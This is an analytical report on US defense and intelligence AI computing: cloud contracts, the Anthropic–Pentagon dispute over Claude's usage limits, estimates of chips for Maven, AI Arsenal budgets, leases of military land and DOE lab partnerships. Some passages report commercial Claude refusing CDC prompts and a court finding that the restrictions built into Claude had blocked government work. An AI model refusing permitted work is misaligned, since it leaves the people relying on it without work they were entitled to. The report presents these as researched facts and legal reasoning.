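Amazon has announced a plan to spend up to $50 billion on government computing. The $564 million obligated to Amazon under JWCC in nearly four years is about 1 percent of that amount, and all $3.9 billion in JWCC orders, which Amazon shares with three competitors, is less than 8 percent. JWCC purchases at this rate would not pay for the plan. Amazon must be counting on other contracts, such as those with intelligence and civilian agencies, or on much higher demand from the military. It could also build less than the maximum it announced.

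### The successor to JWCC

JWCC's original three-year ordering period ended in December 2025. The government could then extend it twice, by one year each time, and the second extension would run from December 8, 2026, to December 7, 2027. DISA plans to replace the contract with the JWCC Unified Cloud Marketplace, where defense offices could buy from many more suppliers.

DISA first proposed three contracts, in a May 2026 notice that the procurement site FedOps (2026) reproduced:

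- Hyperscalers, the companies with very large data center fleets, would provide core infrastructure and platforms.
- An "everything-as-a-service" contract would cover software, platforms and infrastructure from other cloud companies.
- A third contract would be for small businesses and newer commercial suppliers.

DISA later combined the second and third into one contract, called Premier, and named the hyperscaler contract Core. The plan still has three tiers of supplier, but users would see a single marketplace. Jeff Marshall, who runs DISA's hosting and computing directorate, told MeriTalk that the agency was "trying to keep the contract concept away from the user base".

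Premier could matter for AI because smaller cloud companies that rent out chips cannot sell through the current JWCC. Under Premier, they could sell infrastructure to the military once DISA authorized their services. Suppliers in the newest tier could begin joining the marketplace while still seeking authorization, so officials could evaluate their products earlier.

DISA planned to release the hyperscaler solicitation on August 24, 2026, according to SamSearch's *DISA to Release JWCC Unified Cloud Marketplace Solicitation on August 24* (2026). The agency posted a draft on August 20 and issued the final version in early September, with bids due on October 6. DISA's *2025 Forecast To Industry* (2025) put the award in the third quarter of fiscal 2027, which runs from April to June. Washington Technology reported that DISA expected to issue the final solicitation for Premier later, in early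 2027, and choose suppliers in the third quarter of that year.

Core has a ceiling of $21.6 billion, 2.4 times JWCC's, but it could also last twice as long. Its ceiling averages $2.16 billion a year over 10 years, only 20 percent more than JWCC's average of $1.8 billion a year over five. Edwards (2026) reports in *DISA Seeks Offers for $21.6B JWCC UCM Core Cloud IDIQ* that the contract is also for customers across the federal government, so some of the money may go to civilian work.

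AI is a larger part of the new contract's requirements. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon’s JWCC follow-on would create cloud marketplace, expand AI and edge computing* (2026) reported that the draft called for suppliers to offer AI, including services for training models, at every classification level. The draft also sought equipment that could work with a poor connection, possibly including modular data centers that troops could deploy. These requirements oblige companies to make AI services available but do not commit the department to buying any particular number of chips.

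### Amazon's $1 billion in credits

Amazon has offered US intelligence agencies up to $1 billion in migration credits, which make spending an even poorer measure of use. Any agency on the existing intelligence contract with Amazon can earn the credits by moving qualifying systems to the company's cloud. CIA Director John Ratcliffe confirmed that the CIA would take part, according to GovCon Wire's *AWS Launches $1B IC Cloud Incentive Program, Expands AI Investments* (2026).

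Suppose an agency uses computing worth $10 million at Amazon's prices and pays $3 million of the bill with credits. Its recorded payments to Amazon would be $7 million. If it used the same amount of computing the next year without credits, its recorded payments would rise 43 percent, to $10 million.

The credits could be large compared with Amazon's known defense sales. If agencies claimed the full amount evenly from the end of June 2026 to October 2030, they would receive about $230 million a year. Amazon's recorded JWCC obligations have averaged about $150 million a year. This comparison is rough because intelligence agencies have their own contract and their orders are mostly secret.

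Adding the $1 billion in credits to an estimate of government computing would also be wrong, because that figure is a maximum and agencies may claim much less. It is based on the prices Amazon charges, so honoring the credits may cost the company less. Agencies don't have to use the credits for AI, either. Amazon says the savings would free money for AI tools, but an agency could use its credits to run an ordinary database.

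Amazon has made similar offers elsewhere in government. In August 2025 the General Services Administration, which arranges purchases for federal agencies, announced a separate deal for up to $1 billion in credits for civilian agencies (GSA, 2025). AWS also offers up to $50 million in credits for defense work from 2026 to 2028. Readers who see only the "$1 billion" headlines could mistake the civilian deal for the intelligence one, or count the same offer twice.

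The intelligence credits reward agencies for moving existing work to Amazon's cloud. If an agency then shuts down its own computer room, Amazon's share of intelligence computing grows, but the total may not.

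## Commercial AI models on classified networks

Chips in a classified region can run only the AI models that someone has brought inside. Anthropic's Claude models are the best-documented case because the company and the Department of Defense went to court in 2026 over who could limit their use. The court records cover how the military runs a commercial model on a closed network and what influence the developer keeps.

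### From the developer to the user

US defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. According to Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), commercial versions may refuse to work with classified material, so Anthropic trained separate models called Claude Gov to handle it. The Defense Department started using them in March 2025.

A model reaches its users in four steps. Most of the detail comes from *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling by the federal court for the Northern District of California in one of Anthropic's two lawsuits.

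1. The developer trains the model and gives a copy of its weights to the department or one of its main contractors.
2. The cloud company and the department test the copy. They give it prompts that resemble real work and compare its answers with human ones. Anthropic does not run or supervise these tests.
3. Once officials approve the model, it runs on chips inside the sealed region.
4. Users reach it through other software, such as the Maven Smart System, a platform from the contractor Palantir that the military uses for targeting and intelligence.

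If an analyst asks Maven to summarize a day's reports, Palantir's software sends the text to a copy of the model on the closed network, which sends back a summary. The model's developer doesn't receive the reports or the summary.

### What the developer can see, change or switch off

Anthropic limits what people can do with Claude in three ways, and two of them are much weaker on the department's systems.

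| Limit | Commercial Claude | Claude Gov at the Defense Department |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Shapes which requests the model refuses | Also shapes refusals, with changes for national security work |
| Live safeguards | Detect harmful use and sometimes intervene | Record risk scores that Anthropic cannot see, and cannot intervene |
| Usage policy | Anthropic's standard rules | Fewer rules, which Anthropic can enforce only through the contract |

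Anthropic cannot read the department's prompts. It also cannot "access, alter, or shut down" a model after deployment, and the Northern District of California found that the government had offered no evidence to the contrary. Engineers cannot patch Claude like ordinary software. To change its behavior, Anthropic has to train a new model, and the department has to approve it and install it in place of the old one.

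A developer's training decisions can still interfere with an agency's work long afterwards, even if the developer has no live connection to the model. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude, not Claude Gov, refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem.

Other developers may have more access than Anthropic. Google's cleared staff could presumably stop the servers where they operate the company's air-gapped cloud, even if the engineers who trained Gemini could not.

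### GenAI.mil

Most Defense Department staff who use commercial AI at work probably do so through GenAI.mil, which is for unclassified work. According to Kelley's *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (2026), it had almost 1.7 million users by July 2026, out of more than 3 million people the department wants to reach.

The Pentagon's enterprise generative AI portal opened in December 2025 with Gemini. OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok joined it on August 31, 2026, as Vincent reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (2026). All three have IL5 approval. Staff use ChatGPT on the portal for tasks such as planning, policy documents and travel forms.

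GenAI.mil and Maven differ in ways that affect any count of reserved chips. An IL5 cloud can serve other federal agencies on the same hardware, so the chips behind GenAI.mil may not be reserved for defense. Its many users may also send it fairly few requests. One official told Vincent in September that GenAI.mil had no API, the connection that lets other software send requests to a model. Without one, a person has to type each request, whereas connected software can send thousands.

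### Which developers have classified agreements

The agreements of May 1, 2026, raised the number of AI suppliers authorized for the department's most highly classified networks from one to eight, according to Kane and Chaudhry's *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (2026). The table covers the best-known of the eight, along with Anthropic.

| Company | Classified work by December 2026 | Known terms |
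|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | May 2026 agreement; ChatGPT models in Maven | 2025 prototype contract worth up to $200 million; heavily redacted contract for classified networks |
| SpaceX, which owns xAI | May 2026 agreement; Grok in Maven | xAI's 2025 prototype contract worth up to $200 million |
| Google | May 2026 agreement | 2025 prototype contract worth up to $200 million |
| Nvidia | May 2026 agreement | No price or quantity of hardware disclosed |
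| Anthropic | Excluded; department removing Claude | 2025 prototype contract worth up to $200 million |

The May date does not reliably show when each model arrived. Cameron Stanley, the department's chief digital and AI officer, said in a court filing that US forces had used Grok in the first four days of the war with Iran, which began on February 28. This appears to conflict with there being only one authorized supplier before May, unless Grok ran on a different network or under a separate approval.

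The main known condition is that the department may use the models for any lawful purpose. Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered in January 2026 that every contract for AI services include this term. The companies that signed in May presumably accepted it, but most of their classified contracts remain secret.

The Intercept, a news organization, obtained more than 400 pages of contract documents through a lawsuit. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes the Pentagon's 2025 deals with AI companies as agreements to build prototypes for uses from logistics to "warfighting". Only one of the released contracts, OpenAI's, covers deployment on classified networks.

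In another of the documents, the department asked OpenAI for a model with "minimal refusal rates". According to Biddle's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026), OpenAI says the document was a draft and that it rejected the wording. A government lawyer told The Intercept that the document was the signed version, then withdrew that confirmation hours later. Either way, the department wanted a say in how OpenAI trained the model, since a developer has the most influence over a closed network through training.

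### Anthropic's two limits

The dispute began in fall 2025, when Anthropic and the department were negotiating to put Claude on GenAI.mil. The department asked for the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Both restrictions were already in the usage policy covering the department's existing work.

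Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could kill civilians or US troops. It was also concerned that existing surveillance law did not account for how much AI could infer from large collections of data about Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he knew of no case in which the limits had obstructed a military operation, and offered to help the department move to another supplier.

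The department mainly argued that a company should not be able to veto lawful military decisions. Emil Michael, the department's chief technology officer, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that officials would have to call the company "in real time" for an exception to a limit. Anthropic denied that it had asked for any role in approving operations.

Michael also said that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in an operation abroad, and that this made him doubt whether the software would keep working. Press reports identified the operation as the January 2026 capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Amodei had told the department that Anthropic did not object to Claude's use in the operation.

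Hegseth gave Anthropic until February 27 to accept the department's terms. If it refused, he said, he would declare the company a supply-chain risk, or he might obtain Claude without the limits under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply it. Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and gave departments such as Defense up to six months to phase them out.

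The war with Iran started a day later. US Central Command used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritize about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to Kane and Chaudhry. The department was therefore relying on the model in combat just after breaking with its developer, Anthropic, which had no technical way to stop it.

### Two courts, two rulings

In early March Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, and Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court. One law concerns sabotage or subversion by an "adversary", while the other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, concerns the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product to disrupt or deny its use.

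Anthropic won the first case on August 27. Judge Rita Lin of the Northern District of California ruled that the government had illegally retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had not given it a fair chance to respond. By then the government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic had backdoor access to deployed models. It had also conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" AI model, and argued instead that it had lost trust in the company.

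Lin found it hard to reconcile that distrust with the department's behavior. Invoking the Defense Production Act would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security. On March 4, a day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a contract. Government agencies later worked with Anthropic on Mythos, a newer model.

Anthropic lost the second case on September 25, when the D.C. Circuit voted two to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) to uphold the exclusion under the 2018 law. The majority noted that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude and that these had stopped it from doing government work "on more than one occasion". The judges did not doubt the company's good intentions, but held that the law applies to its conduct regardless of motive.

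Anthropic had argued that it had no kill switch. The court answered that Anthropic shapes the model's behavior each time it trains a new version, and that the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". In other words, the department could keep running an old copy without Anthropic's help, but that copy would become increasingly outdated.

This influence matters more because the department's January 2026 strategy requires it to adopt leading models within 30 days of their release, which gives each supplier frequent chances to change what the military's AI will and won't do. Lin pointed out that the department can test every new version before adopting it. However, Kane and Chaudhry argue that the department has not expanded its testing staff and facilities to match the number of suppliers, and that 30 days is too little time to find out how a model fails.

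Replacing Claude with a model from OpenAI, Google or xAI leaves the same weakness, because those companies also train the models they supply and so have influence over future versions. Using several suppliers reduces that influence, since the department can switch if one delivers a model it does not want.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" in the 2018 law as covering only "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means", and Anthropic had openly stated its limits. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the department's demands or risk the same designation. The trade group CCIA, which had supported Anthropic in court, makes a similar argument in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). It fears the government can now use the law to pressure contractors in ordinary negotiations.

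The two rulings can both stand because they apply different definitions of risk. The exclusion under the 2018 law remains in force. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the court had not ruled on the request by November 20, when Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) appeared. Morse expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed panels that sided with the president's administration in three major cases since 2018.

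### Moving classified work off Claude

In early March the department's chief information officer gave offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. On September 10, about a week after the deadline, Michael said that roughly 90 percent of the classified work had moved to other models. All the Maven work had moved "months ago", and he expected the rest to follow by the end of September, according to Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026). The department does not appear to have publicly confirmed that the move is complete.

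Michael said some Maven users preferred newer ChatGPT models to Claude and found Grok faster than both. He was defending his own decision, so his account is weak evidence about which model is best.

The dispute shows how operational control is divided when an agency runs a commercial model on a closed network. The department decides who uses the deployed copy and for what, and can replace it, while the developer decides how to train the next version and on what terms to offer it. Neither needs to own the chips to make these decisions. When the department replaces Claude, the cloud company can run another developer's model on the same hardware, if the software supports it, without changing the amount of reserved capacity.

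### How many chips Maven's use would need

Stanley's court filing in a lawsuit over a Mississippi power plant contains a rare figure for AI use on a classified network. Maven's users process nearly 2 billion tokens (the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes) a day on the department's top-secret network, according to Terrill's *The unlikely role of Operation Epic Fury* (2026). Stanley put this at about 1.5 billion words, or up to 6 million pages.

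A model performs about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, for each weight it uses to process a token. Many large models use only some of their weights at a time, known as the active parameters. The number of chips needed is then:

H100s = tokens per day × 2 × active parameters ÷ (86,400 seconds × peak operations per second of one H100 × utilization)

Neither the department nor Terrill gives the size of the models, so this estimate assumes 100 billion active parameters. Processing two billion tokens a day would then take 4 × 10²⁰ operations, or about 4.6 × 10¹⁵ a second. An H100 peaks at about 2 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations a second.

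Utilization is the share of that peak a chip achieves on average. Maven's daily use would need about 8 H100s at 30 percent utilization and about 80 at 3 percent. The 3 percent figure is plausible because chips often wait for data from memory while they generate text, and because demand varies. If demand in a system's busiest hour were ten times the average, and the system ran at 30 percent in that hour, it would average 3 percent over the day.

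| Assumed active parameters | H100s at 30% utilization | H100s at 3% utilization |
|---|---|---|
| 20 billion | 2 | 16 |
| 100 billion | 8 | 80 |
| 1 trillion | 80 | 800 |

If the models use 16-bit numbers, which an H100 processes at half the speed, every result doubles. The formula leaves out the work of relating each token to earlier ones, which grows with the length of a document.

The smallest results are probably too low because a model needs enough chips to fit in memory, however few people use it. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a model with a trillion weights in total, at one byte each, needs at least 13 H100s. Maven offers more than one model, which adds to the memory required.

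The largest result at 16 bits, 1,600 H100s, would be about 7 percent of the hypothetical cluster of 23,000 H100-equivalents. It would be less than 2 percent of the 100,000 GPUs in Amazon and Nvidia's government plan, assuming each is at least as fast as an H100. The government had little reason to understate the figure, because it was trying to show the court how heavily it relied on AI.

Maven's text processing on one network could therefore run on a small part of the classified capacity that companies have announced. The token count leaves out training and adapting models, other platforms and agencies, and Maven users on other networks. It also leaves out spare hardware, such as a complete backup in a second region, which would double the number of reserved chips without changing the token count.

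## Dedicated clusters run by contractors and planned government-owned data centers

Agencies can also get AI chips outside the big cloud companies' classified regions. A contractor can own and run a cluster for them, or the government can buy its own chips and hire a contractor to run them. The Army and Air Force are also offering companies land on military bases for commercial data centers, and the military may get some of the computing power. Ownership matters most when an agreement ends, because the owner normally decides where the chips go next.

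| Arrangement | Land and building | Chips | Who can reassign the chips when the contract ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor-owned cluster | Contractor or its landlord | Contractor | The contractor, after the agency releases the hardware |
| Government-owned, contractor-run cluster | Government | Government | The government |
| Commercial data center on a base | Military land, company's building | The developer or its tenants | The developer or its tenants |

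Suppose the hypothetical cluster of 10,000 chips serves one intelligence agency for five years. If a contractor owns the chips, it can move them to a commercial data center afterward and rent them to anyone, though any drives that held classified data would probably have to stay behind or be destroyed. Five-year-old chips are worth much less than new ones, so the contractor will try to recover most of their cost during the contract. If the government owns the chips, it can hire another contractor to run them or give them to another agency, but it also bears the loss in value as they age.

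A lease of military land can last for decades, long enough for the company to replace its chips and change its customers several times.

### CoreWeave and Leidos

CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents GPUs to AI developers, plans to offer its service inside SCIF-accredited data centers for the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. It announced the plan on July 30, 2026, jointly with its partner Leidos, a large defense and intelligence contractor. CoreWeave would provide the infrastructure, networks, storage and the software that assigns jobs to chips. Leidos would help to get the system accredited, prepare data, handle cyber operations and deal with the agencies (CoreWeave, 2026).

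CoreWeave and Leidos did not announce a number of chips, a location, a price or a start date. Their agreement is between two suppliers, and neither named a customer or mentioned an order from an agency. They called the features "envisioned" and said that deployment would depend partly on "federal appropriation priorities". The headline *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies* (Constantin, 2026) is therefore stronger than the evidence. The plan adds no known capacity until an agency places an order or the companies report installed hardware.

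Constantin argues that the main obstacle is clearance rather than a shortage of chips. CoreWeave already has many GPUs, and Leidos has long experience with accreditation and cleared staff. The plan could also make CoreWeave less dependent on the few very large customers that provide much of its business.

The companies call the service "dedicated", which could mean either a cluster for one agency or one that many agencies share. They have not said who would own the buildings. CoreWeave cannot sell through the current JWCC contract, so agencies may have to buy its computing through Leidos or under a separate agreement.

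### The AI Arsenal

The Defense Department wants to own much more of its AI hardware. It has requested $29.5 billion for its AI Arsenal initiative in fiscal year 2027, which began on October 1, 2026. According to the department's *Fiscal Year (FY) 2027 Budget Estimates* (2026), the money would pay for hardened, SCIF-accredited data centers at several sites, along with an initial fleet of GPUs and AI supercomputers. The department now funds "scattered clusters" of GPUs, and it expects planning its purchases together to increase its buying power.

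A Pentagon official called the initiative "government-owned AI infrastructure" in DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal*. The official said it would support AI in the department and across the federal government, so some of the chips could serve civilian agencies.

The budget documents do not give the number of sites or GPUs. At Epoch AI's figure of $38 billion per gigawatt, $29.5 billion would buy nearly 0.8 gigawatts of IT power. That is about 45 times the hypothetical cluster, or roughly a million H100-equivalents, and just under 7 percent of the world total Epoch AI counted in early 2026. The real number could be lower because hardened buildings with SCIF accreditation cost more than ordinary ones, or higher if the department buys newer chips that deliver more computing per dollar.

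### How the $4.2 billion, $29.5 billion and $46 billion fit together

News reports have given three different figures for the Pentagon's AI infrastructure request. The budget lines in the department's *Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) show that the two smaller figures are parts of the largest.

| Part of the request | Who would receive the money | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| AI Arsenal, for data centers and chips | Office of the Secretary of Defense | $29.5 billion |
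| "Sovereign AI Infrastructure" procurement | DISA | $4.2 billion |
| Operation and maintenance | DISA | $12.3 billion |
| Total | | $46.0 billion |

MeriTalk reported the $4.2 billion from the initial budget documents, before the department published the details. Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military's own AI infrastructure* reported that the budget line had received no money in the previous two years and that its source document did not name the agency in charge. The later overview assigned the line to DISA. Adding all three figures gives $79.7 billion, but counts $33.7 billion twice.

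The names add to the confusion. The department uses "AI Arsenal" for the $29.5 billion, but *Understanding the President’s FY 2027 Budget Request for the Department of War*, a summary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes the whole $46 billion as a multi-year investment in a "sovereign AI arsenal". The department has put the full amount in its 2027 request, so the $46 billion is not an annual cost.

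The department also requested $1 billion to set up a National Security Investment Fund, which would invest in areas such as manufacturing and energy. This money is in the same procurement account as the AI Arsenal and brings that account's mandatory request to $30.5 billion. DefenseScoop described the fund as part of the AI Arsenal money, but the department's tables list it separately.

### How much the government would own

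Some of the $46 billion would go to hardware that companies own. The department's overview includes "strategic investment in specific contractor owned contractor operated capabilities" but gives no amount. A service like the one CoreWeave and Leidos plan could fit that description, although neither company has said it expects money from this request. CoreWeave uses "sovereign" for a company's cloud and the department uses it for a program that is mostly about government ownership, so the word doesn't indicate who owns the hardware.

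The rest of the plan includes a central system for training models and regional computing centers in the United States and abroad, close to the headquarters that direct military operations. The department also wants small computing units in containers that troops can take into the field, which would be missed in a count of large data centers.

It is less clear how the department would pay for the buildings. It usually pays for new military buildings from a separate military construction account. The mandatory request includes $407 million in the defense-wide part of that account, all for homeland and missile defense projects. The AI Arsenal would therefore have to pay for its data centers out of its procurement money, unless the department moves funds or uses company-owned buildings.

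### Contractors running government-owned systems

The Pentagon has not said who would operate the AI Arsenal. DISA's $12.3 billion for operation and maintenance could pay for contractors as well as electricity and repairs. The Pentagon could follow the model of the Energy Department's national laboratories, where contractors already run government-owned supercomputers.

In a dedicated cluster run by a contractor, the government buys the chips and the contractor's cleared staff run them. The government normally keeps legal title, so the contractor has to hand over the equipment when its contract ends. Under JWCC, by contrast, Amazon keeps the hardware.

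Changing the operator of a government-owned data center could still be difficult, because a new contractor needs cleared staff who understand the system and the old one may be the only company that has them. The government can reduce this risk by requiring good documentation and a period in which both contractors work together. If the contractor owns the cluster, the agency could lose the chips as well as the staff.

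Government-owned chips would also need replacing. The budget line that contains the AI Arsenal has about $1.2 billion planned for fiscal years 2028 to 2031 for all its programs combined, or 4 percent of the $29.5 billion. The department could request more mandatory money later or use another account, but its published plan for this line does not include enough to replace the chips.

### What Congress has approved

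All of the $46 billion is "mandatory" funding that depends on a reconciliation bill, a type of budget bill that the Senate can pass with a simple majority, without the 60 votes needed to end debate on most other legislation. Most defense funding is discretionary, which means Congress provides it through annual appropriations bills.

The request for AI infrastructure is part of $350 billion in proposed mandatory defense funding. Congress first used reconciliation for defense in 2025, when it gave the department $150 billion, according to Greenberg Traurig. The president's budget does not bind Congress, and some members had already objected to using reconciliation for another large defense increase.

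Funding for the AI Arsenal is especially at risk because the department requested no discretionary money for it. Even if Congress passed the regular defense budget as the president proposed it, the initiative would receive nothing. Lawmakers could add the money to a regular bill, but they would have to fit it in alongside existing programs.

Lackey (2026) reported in *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem* that by July 2026 leading Republican appropriators doubted the reconciliation bill would happen. By then the White House had sent Congress a separate emergency request with $67.1 billion for defense, mostly because of the war with Iran. Lackey found no dedicated money in it for the AI software the president had told agencies to adopt. The closest item was $5.1 billion for "cybersecurity and autonomy". Lackey works for Onebrief, which sells AI planning software to the military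 and would benefit from more funding, but the appropriators' doubts were already public.

Congress does not appear to have approved any of the $46 billion by early December 2026, two months into the fiscal year, and the department has not announced any completed AI Arsenal sites. The initiative is evidence that the Pentagon wants to own more computing power, but the estimate of about a million H100-equivalents is only a rough conversion of a budget request.

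### Leasing military land

The Army and Air Force can attract data centers with much less money from Congress by leasing out land they are not using but want to keep, which federal law allows. In July 2025, President Trump ordered the military to identify suitable sites on its bases and lease them to data center developers. The two services have since offered land at 19 bases.

| Offer | Bases | Lease term | Result by early December 2026 |
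|---|---|---|---|
| Air Force, from 2025 | Five in the continental United States, then three in Alaska | Varies or not announced | No completed data center announced |
| Army, January 2026 | Fort Bliss, Dugway Proving Ground, Fort Hood and Fort Bragg | 50 years | Developers chosen for Fort Bliss and Dugway |
| Army, November 2026 | Nine, including Fort Hood and Fort Bragg again | 25 years, with a possible extension | Proposals due January 18, 2027 |

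The Air Force sites include Edwards in California and Arnold in Tennessee. Most projects other than those at Fort Bliss and Dugway were still at the bidding or evaluation stage when 李 summarized a Financial Times report on the program in *以土地换算力* ("Land for computing power").

The Army's projects are the furthest along. In March 2026, the Army chose the investment firm Carlyle for about 1,384 acres at Fort Bliss, Texas, and the data center company CyrusOne for about 1,201 acres at Dugway, Utah. Funds managed by KKR and BlackRock own CyrusOne. The selections were conditional and gave each company the exclusive right to negotiate a lease, according to the U.S. Army's *Army reaches conditional agreement with private industry for hyperscaled data centers* (2026). The Army expected Fort Bliss to begin operating in fiscal 2027 and Dugway in fiscal 2029.

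In These Times' *Enlisting the Army in the AI Boom* reports that the Army has leased the Fort Bliss land to Carlyle. It also describes opposition from nearby residents, who worry about energy bills and water use in the desert. The Army does not appear to have published the final lease terms.

The developers must pay for the data centers, run them and eventually take them down. The U.S. Army's *Enhanced use lease for commercial data centers* (2026), the January request for proposals, requires them to return the land to its original condition before the lease ends, so the Army would not take over the buildings or the chips. A company that replaced its chips every five years would go through 10 generations over 50 years, and it could decide each time who would use the new ones.

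The government has more say than an ordinary landlord. According to Perkins Coie's *Legal and Regulatory Considerations for Data Center Development on Federal Land* (2026), it may keep regulatory authority and inspection rights on federal land, and projects often have to follow its security and environmental rules. Those powers affect how a company builds and runs the site, but they do not give the Army the use of the company's chips.

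### Computing, power or rent in return

The January request allows a developer to pay in cash, in kind or both. The total must be at least the fair market value of the lease, as determined by an Army appraisal. The Army wrote that its objective was to "maximize the financial return", and it did not require a share of the computing in its public summary.

The Army will receive a "dedicated portion" of each data center's computing power in exchange for land, and will use it for AI-driven weapons and decision-making systems, according to The Washington Times (2026). 李 also describes this exchange. Neither account gives the size of the Army's share. In its earlier announcement, in March, the Army promised only that the projects would "enhance computational capability for the warfighter".

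That share could be small if the developers pay little more than the minimum. If the appraised rent for a site were a hypothetical $1 million a year, and the developer paid it all in computing at a hypothetical $5 per chip-hour, the Army would get 200,000 chip-hours a year, equal to about 23 chips running continuously. Even a rent 10 times as high would cover the use of only about 230 chips. To get more, the Army would need developers to offer far more than the value of the land, which they might do to win a site with fast permits and room for a power plant.

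The data centers would be much larger. Each project would cost about $2 billion, according to 李, while Bloomberg Government's *Army Taps Private Capital to Build Data Centers on Its Bases* (2026) reported only that the companies would invest "billions". The $2 billion would pay for about 53 megawatts of IT power, or three of the hypothetical clusters, if it includes chips, and for a larger site if the tenants buy their own.

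Most of that capacity will probably serve commercial customers, since the Army required each project to be viable without any financial commitment from the Army. Only the portion that the lease sets aside for the Army would be reserved capacity, even if the entire data center stands on a base.

Power is a larger part of the Army's November offer than of its January one. The Army now prefers proposals that combine a power plant and a data center, and will consider a power plant alone, but "Proposals for a data center-only will not be considered", according to the notice quoted in *US Army Declares Plan to Build Private AI Data Centers* (Wilkins, 2026). The January offer invited proposals for data centers, though MeriTalk reported that the leases would also let developers build their own power and water systems.

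The new sites must restore power within an hour of a public grid failure and keep it for at least 14 days, according to *Map shows Army bases proposed for data center projects* (Cook, 2026). Cook describes this as a requirement for the leased site, while *Washington is offering prime military land to tech developers* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes it as keeping the whole base running. The difference matters because a plant that supplies only the data center would not help the base much in a blackout. New Pentagon rules will require most bases to operate for at least three months without outside supplies, so the Army has a reason to want these power plants even if it gets no AI chips.

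## Partnerships between companies and national laboratories

The Energy Department has already made the kind of deal the Army wants, in which a company helps pay for computing capacity on government land and the government uses part of it. Half the computing time on Lux, a supercomputer that opened in November 2026 at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, goes to a government research program and half to paying users. The chipmaker AMD helped fund the machine and will use some of the paid half.

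The Department of Energy has 17 national laboratories, and contractors manage nearly all of them. Most do civilian research, but Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia design and maintain nuclear weapons. The new partnerships are at civilian laboratories, while the weapons laboratories still rely mainly on machines the government bought.

### Buying a supercomputer

Under the older model, the department published its requirements, companies bid, and the winner built the machine. The government paid for it, sometimes through a lease, and the contractor that managed the laboratory ran it. Researchers applied for computing time, which was free if they published their results. Companies that kept their results secret paid the full cost. The supplier might stay to maintain the hardware, but it had no claim on the computing time.

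Oak Ridge got Frontier, its current flagship, this way. In 2022 Frontier became the first supercomputer to reach a billion billion high-precision calculations a second.

Discovery, Frontier's planned successor, also follows "the older, more traditional DOE procurement model", according to Electronics360. The U.S. Department of Energy (DOE) chose it through a competitive procurement. Hewlett Packard Enterprise will build it with AMD's MI430X GPUs and deliver it in 2028, according to StorageReview's *AMD’s Lux Becomes the First Genesis Mission Supercomputer*. Researchers should be able to use it in 2029.

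### Lux

The department announced Lux and Discovery together in October 2025, but described Lux as "the first example of a new commonsense approach to computing partnerships". The Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility, which operates Lux for the department, says AMD is "co-investing" in it. Tom's Hardware, citing Reuters, reported that the laboratory would host both machines, the companies would pay for the hardware and software, and the two sides would share the computing power. That account fits Lux better than Discovery, which the department presented as a purchase.

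Bloomberg Government's *AMD’s AI Chips to Power Supercomputers at Energy Department Lab* (2025) puts the total public and private investment in the two machines at $1 billion. Neither the department nor AMD appears to have published how much of that is for Lux, how much each side paid, or who owns the hardware. The funding split matters because one way of classifying systems as public or private depends on whether a side supplied 25 percent of the funding.

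The split of computing time is much clearer. Lux has 4,032 GPUs in 504 nodes (servers with eight GPUs each), according to EconoTimes' *Arena Physica Plans Heaviside Training on AMD-Powered Lux* (2026). At AMD's peak speed for the chip, that is about 10,000 H100-equivalents, less than half the size of the hypothetical cluster. Oak Ridge offers 3.5 million node-hours a year, enough to run about 400 nodes continuously. Each half of that time is equivalent to running about 1,600 GPUs, or 4,000 H100-equivalents, continuously.

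Half of the computing time goes to the Genesis Mission, the government's program for using AI in science. The other half is for public and private customers, and AMD will use part of it for development and testing. Oak Ridge has not said whether AMD pays for its time or receives it in return for its investment.

At most five customers can use the paid half at once, because the smallest purchase, 175,000 node-hours over six months, is a fifth of the paid time available in that period. Five customers would leave no paid time for AMD.

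Arena Physica, a start-up whose AI model predicts electromagnetic fields, has announced plans to train the model's next version on Lux with AMD. The model could help engineers design antennas and computer chips. According to EconoTimes, the start-up has not disclosed how much computing it will use, what it will pay or which access arrangement it will have.

Lux is an unclassified machine. Its security controls allow export-controlled data, and Oak Ridge plans to add stronger controls that would permit some military technical data. A defense agency could presumably buy time for unclassified work, but neither half is reserved for defense.

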